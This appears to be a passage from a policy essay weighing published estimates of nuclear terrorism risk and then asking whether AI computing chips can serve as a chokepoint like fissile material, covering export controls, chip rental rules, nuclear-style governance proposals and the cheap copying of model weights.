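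In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) analyzes the plot that most writers consider most likely, in which terrorists steal HEU and build their own bomb. He divides it into twenty hurdles and assumes that the group must clear all of them. If the chance of clearing each hurdle is one half, the chance of clearing all twenty is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the chance at each hurdle is one third, the overall chance is 1 in 3,486,784,401. Mueller thinks even one half is absurdly generous to the terrorists, and he points out that building the bomb, which most experts consider hard, is only one or two of the hurdles.

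The two calculations are easier to compare if both get the same number of attempts. The second row of this table gives Mueller's terrorists the six attempts per decade that Bunn assumes:

| | Bunn | Mueller, one half per hurdle | Mueller, one third per hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 1 in 18 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 3.49 billion |
| At least one of six succeeds | 29 percent | 1 in 175,000 | 1 in 581 million |

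### Where the gap comes from

Repeated attempts at the whole plot explain little of the difference between Bunn's figure and Mueller's, since six attempts raise Bunn's about fivefold and Mueller's sixfold. Mueller also considers a hundred attempts. If terrorists had a one-half chance of clearing each hurdle, their chance of succeeding even once would be about 1 in 10,000. He adds that each failure would reveal a weakness that defenders could then fix.

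Being able to choose a route also matters less than one might expect. The groups in Bunn's model spread their attempts over four routes. If they always took the one most likely to work, they would obtain the material 30 percent of the time instead of 20, and the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to 41 percent. Mueller estimates the odds for only one route, because he thinks terrorists are even less likely to be given a complete weapon or to steal one. Adding three more routes, each as likely to work as the first, would at most quadruple his estimate.

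Most of the gap comes from the number of steps. After an attempt begins, Bunn counts three: getting the material, making the bomb and exploding it. Three steps at one half each give 12.5 percent, and three at one third each give 3.7 percent. Bunn's 5.6 percent lies between them, so he gives terrorists no better chance at a typical step than Mueller does. Twenty hurdles would produce Bunn's result if the chance of clearing each were about 87 percent.

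The number of steps in a plot depends partly on how the writer describes it. Mueller says he could have made his list longer by splitting some hurdles into two or three. Splitting a hurdle does not change the plot, so it should not change the estimated chance of success. But if the writer gives each half of a hurdle the same one-in-two chance as the whole, the estimate falls by half. A long list is a good reminder of how much can go wrong, but the chance of success assigned to each step has to rise as the steps get smaller.

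Mueller's method also treats the hurdles as independent, so that clearing one doesn't change the odds of clearing the next. But groups differ in competence, so a group that clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next. Suppose that 99 groups in a hundred have a 50 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, and the remaining group has a 90 percent chance. The average chance per hurdle is still about one half. But the exceptional group clears all twenty 12 percent of the time, so a group picked at random has about a 1 in 800 chance of clearing them all, more than a thousand times better than the average rate suggests. Mueller admits that his hurdles may not be strictly independent, but replies that even a thousandfold correction would leave the odds at one in 3.5 million. That is true if the chance per hurdle is one third, but if it is one half, the same correction gives about one in a thousand.

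Allison replies that Mueller misunderstands how to assess such risks. A group would complete some of the steps before it tried to get the material, so the chance of having cleared them is 100 percent for any attempt that takes place. Other steps are unnecessary. Several also assume that police around the world would be hunting for the stolen uranium, but in the documented seizures nobody had reported it missing. This last objection is the most damaging, because if nobody is looking, all the steps that depend on escaping a manhunt become easier together, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent exaggerates the difficulty.

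The odds also depend heavily on whether a failed step ends the plot. If a group can try each hurdle twice, its chance of clearing each one rises from one half to three quarters, and its chance of clearing all twenty rises to about 1 in 300. With three tries at each, the chance of clearing all twenty is 7 percent, slightly more than Bunn's figure. A group that hires the wrong specialist can look for another, but it gets no second try after an arrest. Michael Levi, a security scholar whom Mueller quotes with approval, stresses that terrorists have to succeed at every stage, whereas the defenders need to succeed only once.

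Levi's view falls between these two. He calls nuclear terrorism a genuine possibility but warns that putting numbers on something so complex and poorly understood usually produces nonsense. He does calculate that a plot facing only ten barriers, with an 80 percent chance of getting past each, would succeed about one time in ten, and he suggests that terrorists who saw such odds might not seriously try. Khan's Libyan customers spent years failing to run machines they had already bought, which suggests that 80 percent is too high for some kinds of work.

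Some of Bunn's inputs look high. He concedes that a 20 percent chance of buying the material may be too much, given how many sellers have offered worthless goods. He also assumes more attempts than anyone has recorded. The three to six known cases imply that each group has a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying each year, rather than the 30 percent he uses, and that change alone lowers his ten-year risk to between 11 and 21 percent. Any undetected attempts would raise it again. Bunn also makes an arithmetic error when he estimates the effect of a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 percent. He reports that the ten-year risk would fall to 9.4 percent, but he starts from 3.4 percent per attempt instead of 5.6. Starting from 5.6 percent gives about 15 percent.

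Bunn's model is still the more useful of the two, because people can investigate and argue about each input. It also gives a way to estimate the effect of better guarding. If guarding halved the success rate of thefts, cut that of purchases by 40 percent, and discouraged a fifth of the attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 14 percent. Mueller's figure cannot serve as an estimate, but he is right that people who find each step possible easily overlook how unlikely it is that all of them succeed.

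Some participants deny that the exact probability matters. Lewis, in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, was amused that Allison and Levi had agreed on this in a debate about the probability. Allison reasons that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences, and that the consequences would be so terrible that a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance call for much the same response. Vice President Dick Cheney had gone further and argued for treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty (Jenkins and Lauder, introduction to *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, 2016).

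This reasoning holds only while the estimates stay within that range. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion. At his 29 percent, the expected loss per decade is $1.17 trillion, and at 1 percent it is $40 billion. Either would justify spending far more on locks and guards. At Mueller's odds of 1 in 175,000, the expected loss is $23 million, which would justify very little. So it matters whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, but for the reasons above, the second figure has little support.

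### What the quiet decades show

Terrorists have never carried out a nuclear attack. In 2008 a congressional commission that included Allison warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Mueller noted that American law counts even a hand grenade as such a weapon, which made the forecast fairly likely to come true. Fifteen years after the warning, the National Academies knew of no case in which terrorists had acquired or built a nuclear weapon.

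In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), Allison describes backing his 2004 forecast with a bet, staking $51 against colleagues' $49 that an attack would take place before the end of 2014. He was happy to lose, but he did not accept that his forecast had been wrong. He argued that a coin weighted to land heads 51 percent of the time will still often land tails, and that it would take a lifetime without an attack to prove his estimate mistaken. He then repeated the forecast for the decade ending in 2024, which also passed without an attack.

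If Allison's estimate of a 51 percent chance per decade were right, two decades would pass without a nuclear terrorist attack about 24 percent of the time. Rejecting his estimate by the usual statistical standard, which requires a probability below 5 percent, would take five such decades, so he is correct that nobody has refuted him. But the two decades without an attack do count against his forecast, because they are four times as likely if the chance per decade is 1 percent, as a sceptic might say. Someone who began by finding the two estimates equally believable should now give the sceptic about an 80 percent chance of being the better guide.

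Garwin's estimate fits the record much less well. At 20 percent per year, the chance of no attack in the 19 years from 2007 to 2026 would be about 1 in 70. Bunn's estimate of 3.4 percent per year is consistent with the record, because it implies an even chance of twenty years without an attack. We can therefore use the record to rule out the highest estimates, but not to distinguish an annual risk of 3 percent from one of 3 in a million.

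Allison also asks whether the world has been lucky or has made an attack less likely. American forces killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and destroyed the camps where it might have worked undisturbed. The United States and Russia secured thousands of Soviet weapons and, under a separate agreement, turned 500 tonnes of HEU into reactor fuel. If these measures worked, they partly explain why terrorists have not carried out a nuclear attack, and a forecast that assumed governments would do nothing was never tested. Mueller objects that such a forecast can never be proved wrong, since its author can always say that governments changed course.

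There is the same disagreement about the spread of nuclear weapons to states. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* cites John F. Kennedy's warning of ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear countries by 1964 as one of many false alarms. Allison thinks Kennedy's fear helped bring about the treaty that kept it from coming true. His explanation is plausible for states because the treaty exists and most countries joined it. The evidence that prevention mattered is weaker for terrorism. Bunn found no confirmed attack on a nuclear site by terrorists who were clearly trying to steal weapons or material, even though security at some sites was poor. He calls this something of a puzzle. Terrorists may have known too little about the sites, or wanted a bomb less than their leaders' speeches implied.

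### Whether a state would give a bomb away

President George W. Bush believed that terrorists would most likely get nuclear weapons from hostile states, and this fear helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the fear is unfounded. They reason that a leader who did not fear retaliation could simply attack, without giving a bomb to people he did not control. Giving it to terrorists would therefore make sense only if he expected that nobody would trace it back to him.

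There is no data on the aftermath of nuclear terrorism, so Lieber and Press studied non-nuclear terrorist attacks. Investigators identified the culprits in about three quarters of the attacks that killed at least 100 people, and in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a close ally. After a nuclear attack, investigators who had identified the group would still have to find its sponsor. A state would entrust a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have no more than two sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

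The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, which summarizes the same research, argues that informants, intercepted calls and pressure on governments matter more in tracing a bomb than matching its radioactive traces to a known stock, which many analysts had assumed would be essential. It urges American officials to stop complaining about the gaps in their laboratory methods, because an enemy who believes them might think it could give terrorists a bomb without being caught.

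The evidence for the first step, identifying the group, is much better than for the second, tracing the state behind it. The 36 cases show that investigators can find the group, but groups often want the credit, while a state would want to stay hidden. For tracing states, Lieber and Press rely only on the list of suspects being short. Still, a leader would have to risk his country on never becoming the obvious suspect. Gallois's calculation applies here too, except that the leader must weigh the chance of being identified as well as the chance of retaliation. Even a modest chance of being identified and punished would make the gift a terrible bet.

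A reader of their article raised the harder case of a country whose security services act semi-independently, where the government might let a faction pass a bomb to terrorists and then blame the faction. Press answered that no leader would trust his survival to the mercy of enemies who had just lost a city. He conceded that a rogue commander might get a bomb if a regime collapsed, but he regarded that as a separate danger from a government deliberately giving one to terrorists.

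Bunn agrees that states are extremely unlikely to hand over a weapon in almost all circumstances. His main exception is a regime that expects to fall anyway. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless he faced imminent overthrow or wanted revenge for it. If they were right, invading a country to stop its ruler from giving terrorists a weapon could create the one situation in which he might do so. The National Academies likewise list war, political instability, corruption and financial crisis as possible reasons for a state to help terrorists. They also think a state might try to disguise a weapon's origin or frame another country.

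If every request to a state for nuclear material failed, Bunn's estimate of the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism would fall only from 29 percent to 28, because nearly all of the risk comes from theft and the black market. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes the same point without calculating the risk. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, therefore considers both how to press governments to guard their material better and how to deter them from giving it away.

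### Iran's unverified uranium

Outsiders cannot currently check Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. That enrichment level is well above the threshold for HEU, and by the agency's measure the material would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the agency stated in a report of 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. Reuters reported that by November Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025.

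The quantity is tiny beside the world's 1,250 tonnes, but it is more than sixty times the weight of all the material in the known thefts Mueller counts. The uranium is unverified but not necessarily missing. Iran's government may know exactly where it is and has strong reasons to guard it, and some of it may lie under rubble where nobody can easily reach it. Lieber and Press's argument still applies to a deliberate gift. Iran has joined Pakistan on their list of sponsors with enough material, but investigating two countries is not much harder than investigating one.

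The greater worry is the danger that Press set aside, a collapsing regime, for which his example was Iran. Since then Iran has fought the 12-day war of June 2025 and another that began on 28 February 2026, in which attackers struck nuclear sites again, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. The government has survived so far. But outsiders usually learn of a loss from the owner, from inspectors or from a seizure, and in past thefts the owner had seldom noticed. Until inspectors return, nobody outside Iran can confirm that the government still has all 440.9 kilograms.

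## Computing power as the candidate chokepoint for AI

The fifth premise of the argument is that the power AI confers needs no input comparable to fissile material. Many AI policy researchers disagree and propose computing power as such an input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for this view. Nineteen people from universities, research institutes and OpenAI wrote it.

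An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who can combine them. Data and algorithms are information, which one developer can copy without leaving less for another, while chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute was the input governments could best control, because outsiders can detect a large collection of chips, sellers can exclude unwanted buyers, computing power can be measured in a standard unit, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

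### From ore to a trained model

An appendix to the paper compares the steps in producing an AI model with those in producing enriched uranium. Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake. A plant then enriches the uranium, either to the low level that power reactors use or to the high level that weapons need. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model whose capability is below or above some chosen level. Sastry and colleagues describe the steps in both cases as long, difficult, expensive and open to monitoring.

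The steps do not match exactly, because uranium passes through the enrichment plant and comes out as the product, whereas chips stay in the data centre and process data. A footnote acknowledges this and compares a chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The trained model is then the counterpart of enriched uranium.

Inspectors count centrifuges because the number determines a country's breakout time, the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The number of chips similarly affects how long it takes to train an AI model. If a training run requires *C* operations and a developer has *N* chips that each perform *r* useful operations per second, the run lasts *C* / (*N* × *r*) seconds, so a developer with half as many chips needs twice as long.

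Sastry and colleagues list several ways the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors cannot identify them by their emissions. A capable model has a very wide range of uses, unlike enriched uranium. The rules against nuclear proliferation also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and they remain a patchwork. The most serious difference is that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of model weights, which lets other people use a model without training it themselves.

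They still found the comparison encouraging. Governments have kept track of nuclear material for decades, few countries have built bombs, and no terrorist has used one, so the controls probably deserve some credit. It is hard to say how much, because many states that could have built a bomb never wanted one, and few terrorist groups are known to have tried.

### Chips and the six tests

The results of the six tests depend on which capability the chips are supposed to control, and are most favourable for training a frontier model.

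Every frontier model so far has needed an enormous amount of compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, released four years earlier. Belfield also co-wrote the paper with Sastry, so his work extends their argument but does not independently confirm it. Chips therefore pass the test of being needed on every route, though less securely than fissile material does. A bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium that is set by physics, while better training methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Some specialized models with dangerous uses may also need little compute.

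Chips do less well on the test about substitutes because, although no other equipment does this arithmetic at a useful speed, weaker chips can stand in for stronger ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate chips against Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a common unit. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. So a Chinese developer can replace one of the newer Nvidia chips with three or four from Huawei, if it can get that many and pay for the extra electricity.

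Chips most resemble fissile material in their cost. AI companies seldom publish what a training run costs, but a rough estimate is possible. In 2024 Belfield put frontier training runs at about 10²⁶ operations. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly modest by the end of 2026. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, such a run takes about 700 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.4 billion, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

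After adjusting for inflation, that is about 25 times what al-Qaeda spent in a year before 2001. Aum Shinrikyo might just have been able to afford one training run if it had sold everything it owned. The companies that train frontier models spend far more. The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly fifteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Belfield thought that a run ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's would be possible by 2030, in a data centre that draws five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Making the chips would be harder than renting or buying them because, by his account, the chip supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

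Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. A rival who takes one apart learns something about its design but still needs a factory that can make it. Centrifuges and the uranium they enrich cannot be copied this way either, but AI models trained on chips can.

The evidence on whether AI computing power can be detected is mixed. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around each building and worked out how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Coloured smears in one image showed that fans were turning, and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that the machines below were running. Combining this evidence with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they put the site's computing power at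 the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

That range is wide, but two analysts with commercial photographs still learned more about the site than inspectors have learned about Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, lists the site at 170 megawatts of computing power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. In this respect, a frontier data centre is far more like Oak Ridge than like Kemp's small centrifuge plant.

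However, Huawei was not hiding, and its own documents helped with the estimate. Ansari points out that one cannot tell from power use whether a data centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Nobody has published how often such a method would raise false alarms. A crate of chips is as easy to hide as a crate of any other electronics. The test therefore supports controlling large sites and counts against controlling individual chips.

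The number of holders depends on whether one counts the makers of chips or their owners. Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control because of their weapons uses, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML, while Nvidia dominates the design of these chips. But the finished chips have many owners, and anyone with money and an acceptable identity can rent them over the internet. A would-be bomb maker cannot rent centrifuges this way.

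### How long the concentration can last

Even this concentration may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent to plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce enough to be excludable, meaning that their owners can keep others from using them. Chips come closest, the article argues, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies will eventually learn to make them, and somewhat less advanced expertise, good enough for most purposes, is already spreading.

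The contrast between computing power and uranium is overstated. Highly enriched uranium is scarce because few governments make it, and if Kemp is right, nearly all of them could. An input can be a chokepoint for decades even if others could reproduce it. It is more useful to ask how far everyone else is behind the leading producers. China is the hardest case because it has the most money, engineers and motive to catch up.

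Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The gap in output between the two countries' leading chip companies is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by the power of each and finds that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. For the two countries as a whole, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States nine times China's compute, while the technology analyst Dan Wang puts the figure at seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

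| What is compared | American side | Chinese side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large data centre | 14 | 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute produced by Nvidia and Huawei | 25 | 1 | Somala and Bye |
| National AI compute, higher estimate | 9 | 1 | Parrack |
| National AI compute, lower estimate | 7 | 1 | Freedom Frequency |

The national gap is probably smaller than the gap in production because Chinese companies have bought or smuggled Nvidia chips and have suppliers besides Huawei. If all the chips at each site worked on the run of 10²⁷ operations, Colossus 2 would finish in about 26 days and Horinger in about a year.

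The gap looks likely to last into the late 2020s. China has trouble making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would produce only about a ninth as much compute as Nvidia. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

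AI Frontiers is right that the concentration of computing power is temporary, but it will last for years. It has affected the models less than the gap in compute would lead one to expect. Wang estimates that American laboratories are only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, although China has a seventh or a ninth of the compute.

### Smuggling, adaptation and renting

The United States began restricting chip exports before Sastry and colleagues published their comparison. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the government began limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2019 and to AI chips in 2022, and strengthened the chip controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped compute exports to most of the world and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration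 announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 percent tariff on those chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that no form of export control can hold China back by itself. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, allegedly through Malaysia and Singapore. Developers who cannot get the best chips also find ways to need fewer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model for much less than its American rivals charged, which the article attributes to better memory management and synthetic data. The article concludes that people will get around any single point of control.

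Smuggling has so far mattered less than government policy, because only an extraordinarily large smuggling ring could supply as many chips as one change in the licensing rules could allow. CFR calculates that legal exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so that shipment would equal some 37 data centres the size of Horinger.

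The point about adaptation is harder to answer. A company with more chips can use the same techniques as DeepSeek and stay ahead, so adaptation need not close the gap at the frontier. But it does lower the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability, and restricting chips cannot prevent that. Chatham House still wants governments to control compute, but to combine limits on large-scale training with checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and for what, because getting around all of these at once is much harder.

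Renting chips was the easiest legal way around the controls until November 2026. A Chinese company could not import certain chips, but it could pay to use them in a data centre in Southeast Asia. On 15 November, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced a rule against such arrangements. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Anyone who exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with exceptions for American companies.

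The rule's threshold is low. By its own measure, it equals about 760 H100s, which would take a century to complete the run of 10²⁷ operations. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training. But it targets companies by where they are headquartered, so it does little to stop a criminal group that rents through a front company in a country the rule doesn't target. A customer refused by one provider can also split the work among several others.

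The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, which the government had never enforced. American export controls now list chips, the equivalent of centrifuges in the uranium comparison, but no longer list model weights, the equivalent of enriched uranium.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear control

If compute can serve as a chokepoint, the institutions that govern nuclear material might offer a model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and groups them by topic: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

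One of the works she describes is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Their strategy has three parts. The United States would use AI to become more competitive. Rival states would deter one another from using vastly superhuman AI to seize control, because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Governments would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by securing chips, protecting model weights and building technical safeguards against misuse.

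Deterrence and denial complement each other because they apply to different opponents. The threat of an attack can deter a government that has a huge data centre to lose. A terrorist group has no data centre to threaten, so the strategy depends on keeping it from getting the chips and the model weights.

Belfield has proposed the most detailed AI version of the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier training, check that countries met them and help to share the benefits, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. To give countries a reason to comply, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty similarly forbids its members to supply nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks the threat of losing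 access to chips would work because they go out of date within years or even months, so a country could not escape it by stockpiling them.

The first step would be a register of who owns each advanced chip. Belfield thought it could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. SpaceX now has the largest data centre but is not on his list, which shows how fast the industry changes. Nvidia's reports would still have included its sales to SpaceX. Later chips could help to prove their own location. An inspector would send a chip a coded question and time the reply, which would arrive too late if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

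Klyman and Piliero (2024) object in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear controls depend on a line between civil and military use that AI lacks. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing plutonium, so a government that does either invites suspicion. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and nothing about its training would reveal which use its owner intended.

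Klyman and Piliero exaggerate how clearly civilian and military uses of nuclear material are separated. Some countries still reprocess fuel or use highly enriched uranium (HEU) for civilian purposes, and this overlap led Barnard's board to reject inspection alone in 1946. Belfield would address the overlap in AI by regulating quantity, so that any training run above a threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, requires scrutiny whatever its purpose. The 20 percent enrichment threshold for HEU works similarly. But uranium enriched to 90 percent has few peaceful uses, while the largest AI models have thousands, so a compute threshold would mostly catch harmless projects. This is a strong objection to treating a large training run as evidence of bad intent, but it does not weaken the claim that such a run needs chips, and Klyman and Piliero agree that governments can control who has enough of them.

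Belfield's plan has become harder to carry out since he wrote it, for both political and technical reasons. He assumed that American rules would require developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order behind those rules in January 2025. The European Union still regulates AI by computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ansari found that neither these rules nor Britain's voluntary system included an independent check on the figures companies report. He also rated twenty technical methods of control and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips, were the least developed. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and about four more years to get them into wide enough use. By then, fewer of the world's chips may come from factories that the United States and its allies can influence.

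The history in Hatz's review is also discouraging about the politics. One study she covers concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve an American monopoly, and that the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Belfield expects his proposed agency to begin with American allies and without China. China would probably see that arrangement as closer to the Baruch Plan than to the treaty.

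Hatz defends the nuclear analogy because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows what failed before, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits do not require chips to resemble uranium, but copying an institution such as the IAEA does require a close resemblance, as she acknowledges. Her findings therefore cannot settle whether chips are a chokepoint. She also included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations, so their number shows how much interest the comparison attracts, but not how many scholars accept it.

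### Who can train a frontier model

Fissile material has kept nuclear weapons with governments, but chips do not do the same for AI. Access to chips depends on how much money an organization has and whether it can spend it openly. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Few governments could match what the largest technology companies now spend.

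The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI came close to the frontier. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a report in The Information that the company got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, and that this access was vital in training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia because of the new American rule. A private company without chip factories could thus train a strong model, as long as it had wealthy backers and data-centre owners willing to rent it chips.

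A group that must hide has neither. Smuggling chips would also help it less than stealing HEU would help a group that wanted a nuclear bomb. A bomb takes about one part in 50,000 of the world's HEU, which a single theft could provide. A group with a thousand smuggled H100s would need nearly eighty years for the run of 10²⁷ operations. To finish within a year, it would need about as many chips as Huawei has at Horinger and a power supply visible from space.

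The need for chips therefore keeps small groups from training a frontier model, probably more effectively than the need for centrifuges now keeps them from enriching uranium. It is a much weaker obstacle to running a model that somebody else has trained.

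## Copying and falling costs: how long an AI barrier lasts

Training an AI model takes an industrial effort, as enriching uranium did at Oak Ridge, but the result is a file, which people can copy as easily as a bomb design. The effort needed to reach a given level of ability also shrinks every year. Enrichment became cheaper too, but mostly in one step, when engineers replaced gaseous diffusion with the centrifuge. The need for chips therefore keeps an AI capability scarce only until somebody publishes or steals the weights, or training a similar model becomes cheap.

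### Copies

Let *F* be the cost of making the first unit of something and *m* the cost of each further unit, so that *n* units cost *F* + (*n* − 1) × *m*. For nuclear weapons, *m* stays large. By the IAEA's measure, a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a thousand bombs take 25 tonnes, and somebody has to enrich every kilogram. For model weights, *F* can exceed a billion dollars, while *m* is the price of the disk space for another copy. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, was by far the largest open-weight model at the time (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 5.6 terabytes, which a one-gigabit office connection could transfer in about half a day.

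Copying also changes what a theft can do. Someone who steals 25 kilograms of HEU has enough for one bomb, and the next group has to carry out its own theft. One stolen set of AI weights can be copied for every group in the world, and the owner still has the original, so nothing is missing from the inventory. To use invented numbers, suppose five companies hold similarly capable models, and each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of losing a copy to someone who publishes it. The chance that such a model becomes public within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The least careful company matters most because a leak from any one of them is enough.

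Most publicly available weights were deliberately published by their developers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, many of them derived from other people's models. A developer who regrets a release can delete only its own copy. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 companies and organizations, defends open release but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who find no nuclear counterpart to publishing a capability that anyone can use and improve.

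### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Someone who has no copy of the weights can still wait for training to become affordable. Training gets cheaper partly because of algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same result from less computation by using better data, model designs or training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models by pairing old and new recipes with old and new texts, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

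If the two gains multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-millionth of a frontier run of 10²⁷, so the two researchers could have missed improvements that help only large models. They also studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that hardware costs also fall by about 30 percent a year, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as it did the year before. Combined with Patel and Han's result, this means the cost of training to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

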